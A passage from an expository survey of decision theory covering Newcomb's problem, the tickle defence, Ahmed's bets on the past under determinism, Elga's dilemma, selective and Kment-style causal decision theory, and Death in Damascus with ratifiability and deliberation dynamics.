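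Stern considers two ways to close this gap. One counts a choice as genuine only if the agent knows the chance that she will take each option. The other requires the chances of all her options to be equal just before she decides. The second is more demanding, but it also deals with a case in which an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition, so taking up smoking would be evidence against the condition, although it couldn't change the baby's genes. The oracle's news makes her more likely to smoke than not, so on the equal-chances view she no longer has a genuine choice.

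This view is too demanding for ordinary agents. A woman who sees rain and hates getting wet is much more likely to take her umbrella than to leave it, but that is hardly a reason to deny that she chooses to take it. Stern doesn't insist on the view, and allows that if it is false, a new argument against CDT's recommendations may begin there.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried in 1982 to show that EDT, properly applied, also recommends taking both boxes. His argument is a version of the *tickle defence*. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, someone who notices that desire (the tickle) already has evidence that she carries the gene. Lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence, so even under EDT she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

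In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the choice are connected but neither causes the other, so Eells inferred that they have a common cause. Spohn explains that the woman's beliefs and desires are the complete cause of what she does, so any earlier cause can influence her choice only by influencing them. If she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the earlier cause or the prediction, which means that her self-knowledge *screens off* the prediction from her choice.

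Suppose the predictor relies on people's first inclination, and the agent notices that she is inclined to take both boxes. Her credence that the million is there falls to 0.01 and stays there whatever she does next. Taking one box then has an expected value of $10,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. If she had noticed an inclination to take one box, the figures would be $990,000 and $991,000. In both cases EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

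This account of choosing is more believable than one in which the agent's choice has no causes. Her choice has causes, and the predictor uses them, but they all affect it through attitudes she can examine. But the predictor may know more than she does. Stern points out that the predictor might base the prediction on both her inclination and whether she will follow it. Her choice is then still evidence about the prediction after she has noticed her inclination, so EDT again recommends taking one box.

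Eells could reply that whether she follows her inclination also depends on her beliefs and desires, which she knows too. But if she knows them completely, and knows that she will act on them rationally, she can work out what she will do. Her credence in the other option is then 0, so Jeffrey's formula leaves that option's value undefined, as it did for the agent who was certain of taking the $5. The defence therefore works only if she knows enough about herself to screen off the prediction, but not enough to predict her own choice.

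### Causation from the deliberator's standpoint

Huw Price suggests a different way to connect evidence and causation. He and Peter Menzies proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Whether it would be effective is a question of evidence, and depends on how likely the second event is given that the agent freely brings about the first. On this view, beliefs about causes summarize the conditional credences that people need when they deliberate.

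If Price is right, the woman can't hold both of the beliefs that are supposed to create the problem. If taking one box is still strong evidence of the million when she considers it as her own free choice, then it is a way of getting the million, and she should do it. If it is no longer evidence, she should take both boxes. The first answer strangely implies that, from her standpoint, today's choice affects yesterday's prediction. Price would say this seems strange because people's choices are hardly ever evidence, from their own standpoint, about the past.

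Fernandes defends a related account, on which A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For instance, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry because her decision to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will. The account is meant to explain why people care about causes: knowing about them helps people make decisions that are evidence of the outcomes they want.

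Fernandes also argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence of past events that they are trying to secure, and uses this to explain why causes come before their effects. It follows that if the woman's decision to take one box is good evidence that the million is already there, she isn't deliberating properly. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "proper" means, as Price's does on what "free" means. If a free agent can have a predictable character, the predictor's record remains good evidence for the woman, but if a free agent's choices must be independent of earlier causes, we still have to ask whether choosing is intervening.

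### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn recommended taking both boxes from 1976, but he later changed his mind. He came to think that causal decision theorists who complain about the predictor show "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In his 2012 paper, he argues that CDT itself recommends taking only one box if the agent's diagram includes her decision as well as her act.

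He introduces the idea with another version of the smoking case. Suppose the desire to smoke causes lung cancer directly, whether or not the person smokes. Someone who knew this would have a good reason not to want to smoke, and if she could respond to that reason, she would neither want to smoke nor do it. Like the gene, the desire is a common cause of smoking and cancer, but her reasoning can affect the desire, which it couldn't do with the gene.

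Spohn thinks that the decision plays this role in Newcomb's problem:

Decision → Prediction

Decision → Choice of boxes

If deciding to take one box causes the predictor to expect that choice, she has a reason under CDT to decide that way. When she reaches the boxes, she does what she has decided. If we leave the decision out of the diagram, the choice and the prediction are still correlated, and Spohn represents this with an arrow from the choice to the prediction. The arrow is there only because the omitted decision causes both, even though it looks like backward causation.

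Spohn treats the toxin puzzle in the same way. The woman who wants the billionaire's money should be fully decided before midnight, which for Spohn means that she intends not to reconsider. The next day she should drink the toxin "without wasting any further thought". Newcomb's problem is harder because the billionaire asks for an early decision, whereas the woman facing the boxes may not hear about them until the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He compares it to people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold even if they have never thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

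The analogy between decisions and beliefs does seem weak, because a person can have a belief that she has never considered, but a decision is supposed to settle what she will do. If she was already committed to taking one box, her deliberation in front of the boxes only reveals her choice and doesn't control it. If her deliberation could still lead her to take both, she hasn't yet decided, and whatever she decides now is too late to influence the prediction. Other causal decision theorists can agree that deciding earlier would have been good, but they disagree with Spohn about whether she still has a choice when she reaches the boxes.

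### Options from outside the world

The predictor studies the woman as part of the world, and Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, wants a decision theory in which she can think of herself that way too. Herrmann sets two requirements for a model of an agent. It must include all of her reasoning, even her reasoning about herself (*richness*), and it must not include anything she regards as impossible (*austerity*).

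Savage's theory fails both, because its agent has no credences about her own acts and has to rank functions that she thinks nobody could carry out. Jeffrey's theory does better on both counts, but, as in the umbrella case, nothing in the agent's credences and desires identifies which propositions are up to her. Jeffrey thought that identifying one's options was part of deliberation, but in his theory the options are, as Herrmann puts it, "stipulated, from the outside".

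This objection doesn't favour either answer to Newcomb's problem. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a blog post that restates the objection, distinguishes a framework for representing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's framework can be used with either EDT's or CDT's rule, and in both cases someone still has to supply the list of options.

Herrmann's remedy is a test for what an agent believes she controls. If she thinks she controls whether something happens, her credence that it will happen should rise when she learns something that makes it more desirable and fall when she learns something that makes it less desirable. In Herrmann's example, the Titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. Fighting is worthwhile if Apollo comes alone but not if his sister Artemis helps him. Learning that Apollo is alone would therefore make Hyperion think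 he will probably fight, and learning that Artemis is coming would make him think he probably won't. By contrast, a gardener who learns that her plants need water doesn't become more confident that it will rain.

The test requires Hyperion to have credences about his own choice, so Spohn and Levi would reject it. It also makes control a feature of the agent's uncertainty. In any one possible world, Hyperion either fights or doesn't, and he appears to have control only when we look at how his credences vary across many worlds. Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is enough for an agent to count as seeing herself in control, and there is reason to doubt it. A child who trusts her parents to buy her a warm coat may be more confident that she will have one if she learns that the winter will be cold, even though she doesn't see herself as in control of whether she gets it.

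Newcomb's problem gives another reason for doubt. Suppose the woman follows EDT and will learn, before she chooses, whether she may keep the million or must give it away. If she must give it away, she will take both boxes to get the $1,000, and a predictor who foresaw this would probably have left the opaque box empty. If she may keep it, she will take only the opaque box, and the million will probably be there. Her credence in the million therefore rises and falls with its desirability, as Hyperion's credence in fighting does, so by this test she would seem to regard yesterday's prediction as under her control. If she follows CDT, she will take both boxes whatever she learns, and her credence in the million will stay low.

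## A bet on the past and the laws of nature: choosing when the choice may be determined

The predictor in Newcomb's problem sometimes makes mistakes. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle today's choices with no margin of error. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed uses this to construct a bet that CDT seems to get badly wrong. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition on it, P, and Suzie must take one of two bets:

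| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

P is true if yesterday's state of the world was bound to make Suzie take Bet 2 now, and false if it wasn't. Billy tells her this before she chooses. She is certain that determinism is true and also believes she is free to take either bet.

If Suzie takes Bet 1, the past must have caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Her credence in P is 0 given that she takes Bet 1 and 1 given that she takes Bet 2, so under EDT the bets are worth −$1 and $1 respectively, and she should take Bet 2.

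Under CDT, she has to use the same credence in P for both bets, because nothing she does now can affect yesterday. If that credence is p, the calculation is:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever the value of p. CDT therefore seems to recommend Bet 1, which Suzie is certain to lose, over a bet that she is certain to win. If she followed that recommendation, a bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she played.

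The same reasoning supports taking Bet 1 and taking both boxes, so a causal decision theorist might say that the choice between the bets is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were perfect, whereas everyone he tried the bets on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. He adds that only a very odd person would believe in a perfect predictor, whereas some of his best friends are soft determinists, who accept both determinism and free choice.

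One could also cross out the two $10 cells, since Suzie knows that she will end up in neither. That would leave only a loss of $1 and a win of $1. Ahmed answers that CDT doesn't permit this. While Suzie is undecided, she gives some credence to P, and since she thinks she can't influence P, she must use the same credence when she evaluates Bet 1. Crossing out the cells would make her credence about yesterday depend on what she does today, as evidential decision theorists allow.

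On Price's view, causes are means available to a free agent. Taking Bet 2 would then count as causing P to be true, which would rescue CDT. But if determinism is true, the view also implies that every act influences all of its own causes, however long ago they happened. Ahmed thinks a theory with this result is no longer about causation.

The problem also arises without determinism. Suppose the laws involve chance, and some proposition Q about the distant past is 80% likely to be true if Suzie takes the second bet and 20% likely if she takes the first. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first bet's average payoff is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, and the second's is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.20. CDT still recommends the first, because it pays more whether or not Q is true.

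### Whether Suzie controls P

Schwarz doubts that the bet on the past is a serious problem for CDT. In the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he points out that P, as Billy first states it, implies that Suzie will take Bet 2. She can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is not beyond her control, and CDT can agree that she should take Bet 2.

In Ahmed's more careful version, P is the proposition that the exact state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the laws of the actual world together determine that Suzie lowers her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Schwarz thinks the words "the actual world" cause confusion. He compares a bet that everything is just as it actually is. Suppose the words stand for the actual world in all its detail, including the bets people make. If someone who took this bet had bet against it instead, at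 least one thing would have been different, so she would have won. CDT might then recommend betting against what sounds like a logical truth.

People who hear about Suzie's bet probably understand P in the way that makes Bet 2 a sure winner and gives her control over whether P is true. If P were instead a long list of possible arrangements of particles, Schwarz thinks the case would look like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards raising the hand. He also asks how Billy could find out who had won. If Billy just watches Suzie's hand, whether she raises or lowers it determines what she gets, and CDT recommends lowering it.

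This weakens Ahmed's argument, because people's confidence in Bet 2 may come from versions of the case where CDT agrees with them. But Schwarz accepts that another of Ahmed's cases is a real problem.

### A scientist who denies what she believes

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) discusses a version of this case in which a scientist is finishing a paper about L, a deterministic system of laws. She has to end the paper by either endorsing L or denying it, and she cares only about being right. If her credence in L is 0.9, it seems obvious that she should endorse it.

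CDT can give the opposite answer if it relies on conditionals about what would happen, as Gibbard and Harper's version does. According to Lewis, we evaluate such conditionals by considering worlds where the person acts differently but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. These worlds match the actual one until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" (a minor violation of the actual laws) occurs. Events then follow the laws again. In Ahmed's example, Nixon has not pressed the button on his washing machine. In the nearest world where he presses it, perhaps a single neuron in his brain fires in violation of the actual laws, and an hour later his clothes are clean.

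The miracle does no harm when the question is about laundry, but it matters when the question is about the laws. If L is true and the scientist endorses it, L and the past together determine that she endorses it. In the nearest world where she denies L, the past is the same, so L must be false there, and her denial is correct. Suppose that she thinks she is equally likely to endorse L or deny it if L is true:

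| How things actually are | Credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.45 | Right | Right, since L would have been false |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.45 | Wrong, since L would have been false | Wrong |
| L is false | 0.1 | Wrong | Right |

If being right has a utility of 1 and being wrong 0, endorsing L has an expected utility of 0.45 and denying it 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The difference equals her credence that L is false, so she should deny L even if she is 99% sure that it is true. The last row leaves out some unusual cases, but they never make endorsing L the better option.

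In *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 blog post, Schwarz imagines how someone who followed this advice would explain herself to a colleague. She would have to say that she does believe in L, but that because she denied it, L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she was bound to be wrong either way. She might add that her colleagues should be grateful, because if she hadn't denied L, their own endorsements would have been wrong.

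### Why the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed

Schwarz traces both of Ahmed's cases to the fact that two things can each be beyond someone's control even though together they entail something within it. The scientist can't change the distant past or the laws, but if L is true, the two together entail her choice to endorse or deny L. CDT is supposed to hold fixed whatever she can't affect and vary what she does. If it holds both the past and the laws fixed, her act is fixed too, and CDT has no alternative acts to compare.

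On Lewis's view, if the scientist had acted differently, the past would have been the same and the laws would have been different. Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman hold instead that the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Their view gives the right answer about L. It also implies that the early universe would have been different if she had written another sentence. That may sound absurd, but Dorr points out that the differences could be confined to the exact positions of atoms, which hardly anyone cares about.

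Williamson and Sandgren reply with a second scientist, who is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state. She must endorse or deny the claim that it was. Suppose the claim is true and she endorses it. On Dorr's view, the past would have been different if she had denied it, so her denial might have been correct. The calculation that led the first scientist to deny a law can therefore lead the second to deny a claim about the past that she is almost certain is true.

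In another of Schwarz's cases, a woman has strong evidence that L is true and that the early universe was in a state that, given L, leads to her lowering her arm. She can lower her arm to accept both claims or raise it to reject their conjunction. Raising it is logically incompatible with the conjunction, so she is certain to be right if she raises it but only very likely to be right if she lowers it. EDT therefore recommends rejecting a conjunction she is confident in. This is less clearly a mistake, however, because anyone who raises her arm will have signalled something true, whereas the scientist who denies L has no such guarantee.

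### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that there is a limit to what any account of what would happen can do to avoid these problems. The proof uses two choices, both about whether a woman raises her hand. She thinks D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, is more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one which, given D, leads to her raising her hand now.

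In one choice, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising her hand. She only wants to be right, so she should raise her hand. In the other, she strongly wants H to be true and would slightly prefer not to raise her hand. Since she can't affect what happened in 1900, the argument for taking both boxes implies that she shouldn't raise it, however much she cares about H.

Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values an option by averaging over what might be the case on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and most versions of CDT work this way, though they disagree about what supposing involves. Let Cr<sub>R</sub> stand for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and Cr<sub>N</sub> for her credences on the supposition that she doesn't. The proof can be put like this:

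1. If she should endorse D, then raising her hand must make her more likely to be right than not raising it, so Cr<sub>R</sub>(D) > Cr<sub>N</sub>(not D).
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true as well. So Cr<sub>R</sub>(H) ≥ Cr<sub>R</sub>(D).
3. If she doesn't raise her hand and H is true, D must be false. So Cr<sub>N</sub>(not D) ≥ Cr<sub>N</sub>(H).
4. Putting these together, Cr<sub>R</sub>(H) > Cr<sub>N</sub>(H).
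5. H is therefore more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand. If she cares about H enough, she should raise it in the second choice too.

Suppose the difference in step 4 is 0.1, H has a utility of 100, and keeping her hand down has a utility of 1. Then raising her hand gains 0.1 × 100 = 10 and loses 1.

Similar reasoning shows why a theory can't hold both the past and the laws fixed. If supposing either action left her credences in D and H unchanged, then Cr(D) ≤ Cr(H) by step 2 and Cr(H) ≤ 1 − Cr(D) by step 3, so her credence in D could be at most 0.5. But people can surely be more confident than that in a deterministic theory.

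Every theory of this kind must therefore give up one of the answers. CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals gives up the first. EDT gives up the second, and so does Dorr's version of CDT, although it still recommends taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Elga notes that one might tolerate the wrong answer to the second choice because the woman's desires are so eccentric. Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory" can give both answers because it doesn't average in this way, but it faces counterexamples of its own. Elga, a causal decision theorist, doesn't settle on a solution and says the appeal of the three assumptions "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

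### Combinations with no utility

The calculations so far have assumed that every cell in Suzie's table has a utility. Solomon (2018), in the conference slides *Decision: Impossible*, argues that some don't. His version of the table separates the possible ways for P to be false:

| | The past and the laws determine Bet 1 | The past and the laws determine Bet 2 | Nothing determines her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
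| She takes Bet 1 | −$1 | impossible | −$1 |
| She takes Bet 2 | impossible | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't affect which column she is in, so under CDT her credence in each column is the same whichever bet she takes. To calculate the value of Bet 1, she has to multiply her credence in the middle column by the utility of taking Bet 1 when the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 2. That combination is impossible, so its utility is undefined. This makes the whole sum undefined, and she can't use CDT to choose a bet. EDT avoids the problem because it uses her credence in the middle column given that she takes Bet 1, which is 0, so the impossible cell drops out of the sum.

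This happens even if she isn't certain of determinism, as long as she gives some credence to the past and the laws having already determined her choice, and this matters to something she cares about. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, had made a similar argument about people who are certain of determinism. If they try to estimate the value of each of two options, one of the values doesn't exist, so Pruss concludes that they can't consistently deliberate.

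Ahmed fills in the impossible cells of his table by asking what *would* happen if Suzie took Bet 1 even though the past determined that she would take Bet 2, and gets $10. Solomon objects that any world where she wins the $10 contains a miracle, a different past, or different laws. Suzie is certain that no such world is actual, so it is unclear why she should care what happens there.

He prefers that people treat their present choices as undetermined, like interventions. This is harmless when someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it would leave only the last column of Suzie's table. She would then be choosing between losing $1 and losing $10, so she would take Bet 1. She would have ruled out the possibility that the bet is about, even though she is certain of determinism.

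### Impossible worlds and the actual world

Williamson and Sandgren fill in the impossible cells differently. They adopt Daniel Nolan's proposal that the nearest world where someone acts differently can be an impossible one. That world has the same past and laws as the actual one, but the person does something that this past and these laws rule out. The contradiction has to stay small, or anything might be true there. In Nolan's example, a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle would be much more like the actual one than a world where every proposition was true.

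Since the laws no longer vary with what she does, the scientist would be right to endorse L if it is true and right to deny it if false. Endorsing it then has an expected utility of 0.9, and denying it 0.1. Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2014, but worried about how to assign a value to an outcome that contains a contradiction.

Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution that doesn't require impossible worlds. They suggest that the scientist cares whether the *actual* world obeys L. If she had denied L, a small miracle would have occurred and L would have been false. But the actual world, where she endorses L, would still obey L, so her denial would have been wrong. However, someone could stipulate that the bet is about L itself, not about whether the actual world obeys it. Williamson and Sandgren have to reply that in that case she faces no genuine decision.

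Neither solution is enough by itself. Suppose a physicist tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse it. She now knows that she will be wrong if she endorses L, but the calculation still favours endorsing it. Williamson and Sandgren add a simpler case. A bet pays $100 if the person doesn't actually take it and costs her $10 if she does. If her credence that she will take it is only 0.1, ordinary CDT values taking it at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89 and refusing it at $0. It therefore recommends taking the bet, even though anyone who takes it loses $10.

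Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also tries to keep both the laws and the past. On Gallow's account, if someone had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Each claim sounds right, but if determinism is true, they can't both hold alongside a different choice, so no single possible world contains everything that would have been true. Elga's proof covers any theory that averages over such worlds. A decision theory based on Gallow's conditionals must therefore value options in some other way or give up one of Elga's two answers.

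### Ignoring what the laws rule out

A different response to the bet that nobody can win is to leave impossible outcomes out of the calculation. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose this in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* and call it Selective Causal Decision Theory. In their example, Simone is 99% sure that a proposition about the past is true. Betting on it would win her a $10,000 car if it is true and lose her $10 if it is false. But she also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, even though she can only lose.

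Under the selective theory, Simone crosses out every outcome she is certain would violate the laws. For each option, she divides her credence among the remaining states in proportion to their original credences and calculates the expected utility as usual. She crosses out winning the car, so betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. By the same method, Suzie values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem there is nothing to cross out, so the theory agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes.

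This looks a lot like EDT, and Ahmed thinks causal theorists aren't justified in ignoring these outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson reply that Simone ignores the car because trying to win it would be futile, not because betting would be bad news. She holds her beliefs about the laws fixed while she deliberates, and within those limits she considers only what her options would cause.

Other causal decision theorists say that people like Simone don't face a decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that someone whose choice is already determined can't consistently think that both options are open. Sandgren and Williamson observe that this would imply that determinists never face decisions. Joyce claims more narrowly that a choice becomes "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one" when every state in the table entails a single act. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which two people who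 disagree about the past are offered the same two bets. Barbara would almost certainly lose $100 on the first bet, while Ian would almost certainly win $200 on it. Either of them would almost certainly break even on the second. Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, so it would be strange to tell them that they have nothing to decide.

A harder problem for the selective theory is how sure someone must be that an outcome would violate the laws before she may ignore it. If she must be certain, and Suzie is only 99% sure that the past determines her choice, Suzie must count every outcome and should take Bet 1, which she will almost certainly lose. If near certainty is enough, there has to be a threshold, and a tiny change in her confidence could reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge, but they leave the question open.

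Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples, but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes, as Sandgren and Williamson want. One case where it might not is easy to construct. Suppose the woman facing the boxes were certain that the predictor could err only if something violated the laws of nature. She would have to cross out both taking two boxes and finding the million and taking one box and finding nothing, so she would take one box.

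Kment accepts this result in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. On Kment's theory, the agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. She should follow EDT if she is certain that these facts determine her choice, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, an option's value is an average of its EDT and CDT values, weighted by how likely it is that the facts determine her choice, given that the option is compatible with them.

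This gives sensible advice to Suzie and Simone, and there is no threshold where the advice suddenly changes. But it leaves little of the case for taking two boxes. Suppose the woman facing the boxes thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not earlier facts determine her choice. If earlier facts do determine it, taking one box is better by $979,000. If they don't, taking both is better by $1,000. She should therefore take one box if she gives more than about 0.001 weight to the possibility that her choice is determined. Most people who have thought about determinism would give it more than that.

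Kment's theory can also recommend denying a law that the agent believes in. In one of Kment's examples, she has to assert or deny L and considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence | L | What determines her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | True | The past and L determine that she denies L |
| 2 | 0.1 | True | The past and L determine that she asserts L |
| 3 | 0.3 | False | Nothing |

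Her credence in L is 0.7. But asserting L is compatible only with possibilities 2 and 3, and given that one of those holds, the probability of L is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Denying L is compatible only with possibilities 1 and 3, and given that one of those holds, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. So she should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because most of her confidence in L comes from a possibility in which she doesn't assert it. EDT instead recommends asserting L. In Kment's example, she has only a one in seven chance of asserting L if nothing determines her choice. So if she asserts it, possibility 2 is more likely than possibility 3, and the probability of L is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3/7) = 0.7.

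### Different suppositions for different choices

Elga's proof also relies on the woman making the same suppositions in both choices. What she holds fixed could instead depend on the context. McNamara takes an approach based on context in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, and Elga describes how such an approach might work. When deciding whether to endorse D, she holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, and when thinking about 1900, she does the reverse. She then gets the right answer to both. But if raising her hand endorsed D and she also cared about H, she would need a rule for deciding which to hold fixed, and Elga thinks it is not obvious what that rule would be.

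Fusco compares a deterministic law to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, since both can make an agent's choice evidence about something she doesn't affect. Fusco then tries to avoid Elga's proof by appealing to *decision dependence*, which means that the values of an agent's options can change as she becomes more confident about which one she will take. The proof requires the agent to have the same credences in both choices, but she may not if she is leaning towards raising her hand in one and towards keeping it down in the other. The drawback is that Fusco's advice can then depend on which way the agent is already leaning.

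### Roads that were separate all along

All these repairs try to preserve some form of CDT. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, suggests changing the picture of choice instead. List's decision trees have a single path that forks at the moment of choice. Ahmed thinks we should see decisions as "choices between roads that were separate all along". Each road is a whole history, including the past. The pasts usually differ only in microscopic ways that nobody cares about, but in Suzie's case the difference matters. She takes Bet 2 on the road where P was always true, which is worth $1, and Bet 1 on the road where P was always false, which is worth −$1. She can compare the two roads without considering miracles or impossible worlds.

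It is less obvious that choosing a road gives her control over everything on it. The essay *Can you control the past?* argues that people can in a sense control events they have no causal connection with, including past ones. Its main example is two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. When one writes something on its whiteboard, the other writes the same thing, even if they are light-years apart, so each can apparently decide what appears on both.

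But if control means only that one thing reliably matches another, each program controls the other equally, and the state of the world in 1900 controls Suzie as much as she controls it. Ordinary control has a direction, as when a woman's decision moves her umbrella and not the reverse. Schwarz similarly objects to Dorr's version of CDT that the past might have been different if someone had acted differently, but not *because* of what she did, so she could take no credit for it. The woman in Elga's second choice might want H to be true because it would mean that her great-grandmother had a happy New Year in 1900. If she raises her hand, she may have reason to be glad, but she hasn't made her great-grandmother happy.

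Suzie can still control which bet she takes. Her deliberation is part of both histories, and in each it can lead her to the bet she takes. She doesn't have to step outside the histories to choose, any more than a determinist choosing a shirt does. If Billy pays her according to what he sees her hand do, this ordinary control is enough to get her the dollar. She doesn't have to treat the past as something she can choose unless the payment depends on a separate record of it.

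## Death in Damascus: when deliberating changes what is best

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks Suzie's Bet 1 above Bet 2 whatever she believes about the past, and two boxes above one whatever the woman facing them believes about the prediction. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper described a case where the ranking depends on what the agent thinks he will do, and CDT ranks whichever option he is leaning towards below the other.

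In the old story behind *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo by camel that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if it correctly lists the city he will be in. The man can't change the book's entry for tomorrow. But whether he stays in Damascus or goes to Aleppo, his choice is strong evidence that the book lists the city he chose.

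| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| He goes to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the predictions are perfect, and let p be the man's credence that he will be in Damascus. (Levi and Spohn would deny that he can have such a credence while he is deciding.) Then p is also his credence that Death will be there, and CDT uses it to evaluate both options:

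Aleppo: 10p

Damascus: 10(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 2, so he should go to Aleppo. But if this persuades him that he will probably go there, and p falls to 0.2, Damascus is worth 8 and Aleppo 2. Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids this reversal. Given that he goes to either city, he is certain that Death is there too, so EDT values both options at 0.

### Options that still look best once chosen

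Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen option would still rank highest by the credences the agent would have once he had finally decided on it. Neither of the man's options is ratifiable. If he decides to stay in Damascus, p rises to 1, so Aleppo is worth 10 and Damascus 0. If he decides on Aleppo, these values are reversed.

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to bring EDT into line with CDT. Suppose the woman in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box but hasn't yet reached for it. Her decision makes her 99% confident that the million is there, and given that confidence, she would expect another $1,000 from taking both boxes. If she has decided to take both, she is 99% confident that the million is missing, but taking both is still better by $1,000, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded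 that ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree in every case.

His definition treats deciding and acting as separate, since the woman has to imagine deciding on one box and then taking two. Paul Weirich and Harper instead ask whether an option ranks highest under CDT, supposing that the agent actually takes it. This avoids the mistake at Jane's creek, which was to judge a decision by the value of an act it might not produce.

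Tossing a coin would be a ratifiable option for the man if Death could predict that he would toss it but not how it would land. Once he decided to toss it, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city, so he would have nothing to gain by choosing a city himself. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. Game theorists similarly advise a player whose opponent is good at predicting his choices to flip his penny.

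In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) warns against relying on randomizing devices. Somebody might penalize the agent for using one, and an agent who can toss a coin can usually ignore the result.

### Deliberation as repeated adjustment

Skyrms modeled what happens if the man keeps thinking. At each stage, he calculates the expected utility of each option from his current credences. He also calculates the value of the *status quo*, which is the average of those expected utilities weighted by his act-credences. He then becomes more confident that he will take the options that are better than the status quo and less confident that he will take those that are worse, without dropping any of them to zero at once. His new act-credences change his beliefs about where Death is, so he calculates again, and he continues until his credences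 stop changing.

In this case, that happens when p is 0.5 and both cities are worth 5. If p is higher, Aleppo is better than the status quo and p falls. If p is lower, Damascus is better and p rises.

Now suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 1. Aleppo is then worth 10p − 1, and Damascus is still worth 10(1 − p). They are equal when 20p = 11, so the resting point moves to p = 0.55, where both are worth 4.5.

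Under one adjustment rule that Joyce gives, the man multiplies his credence in each act by that act's expected utility and divides the result by the value of the status quo. The rule requires positive utilities, so the table adds 1 to the utility of every outcome, which doesn't affect how the options compare. The man starts 80% confident that he will stay.

| Credence that he will stay in Damascus | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Value of the status quo |
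|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 0.556 | 5.44 | 5.56 | 5.49 |
| 0.551 | 5.49 | 5.51 | 5.50 |

The first step, for example, is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. Each later step brings him closer to 0.55.

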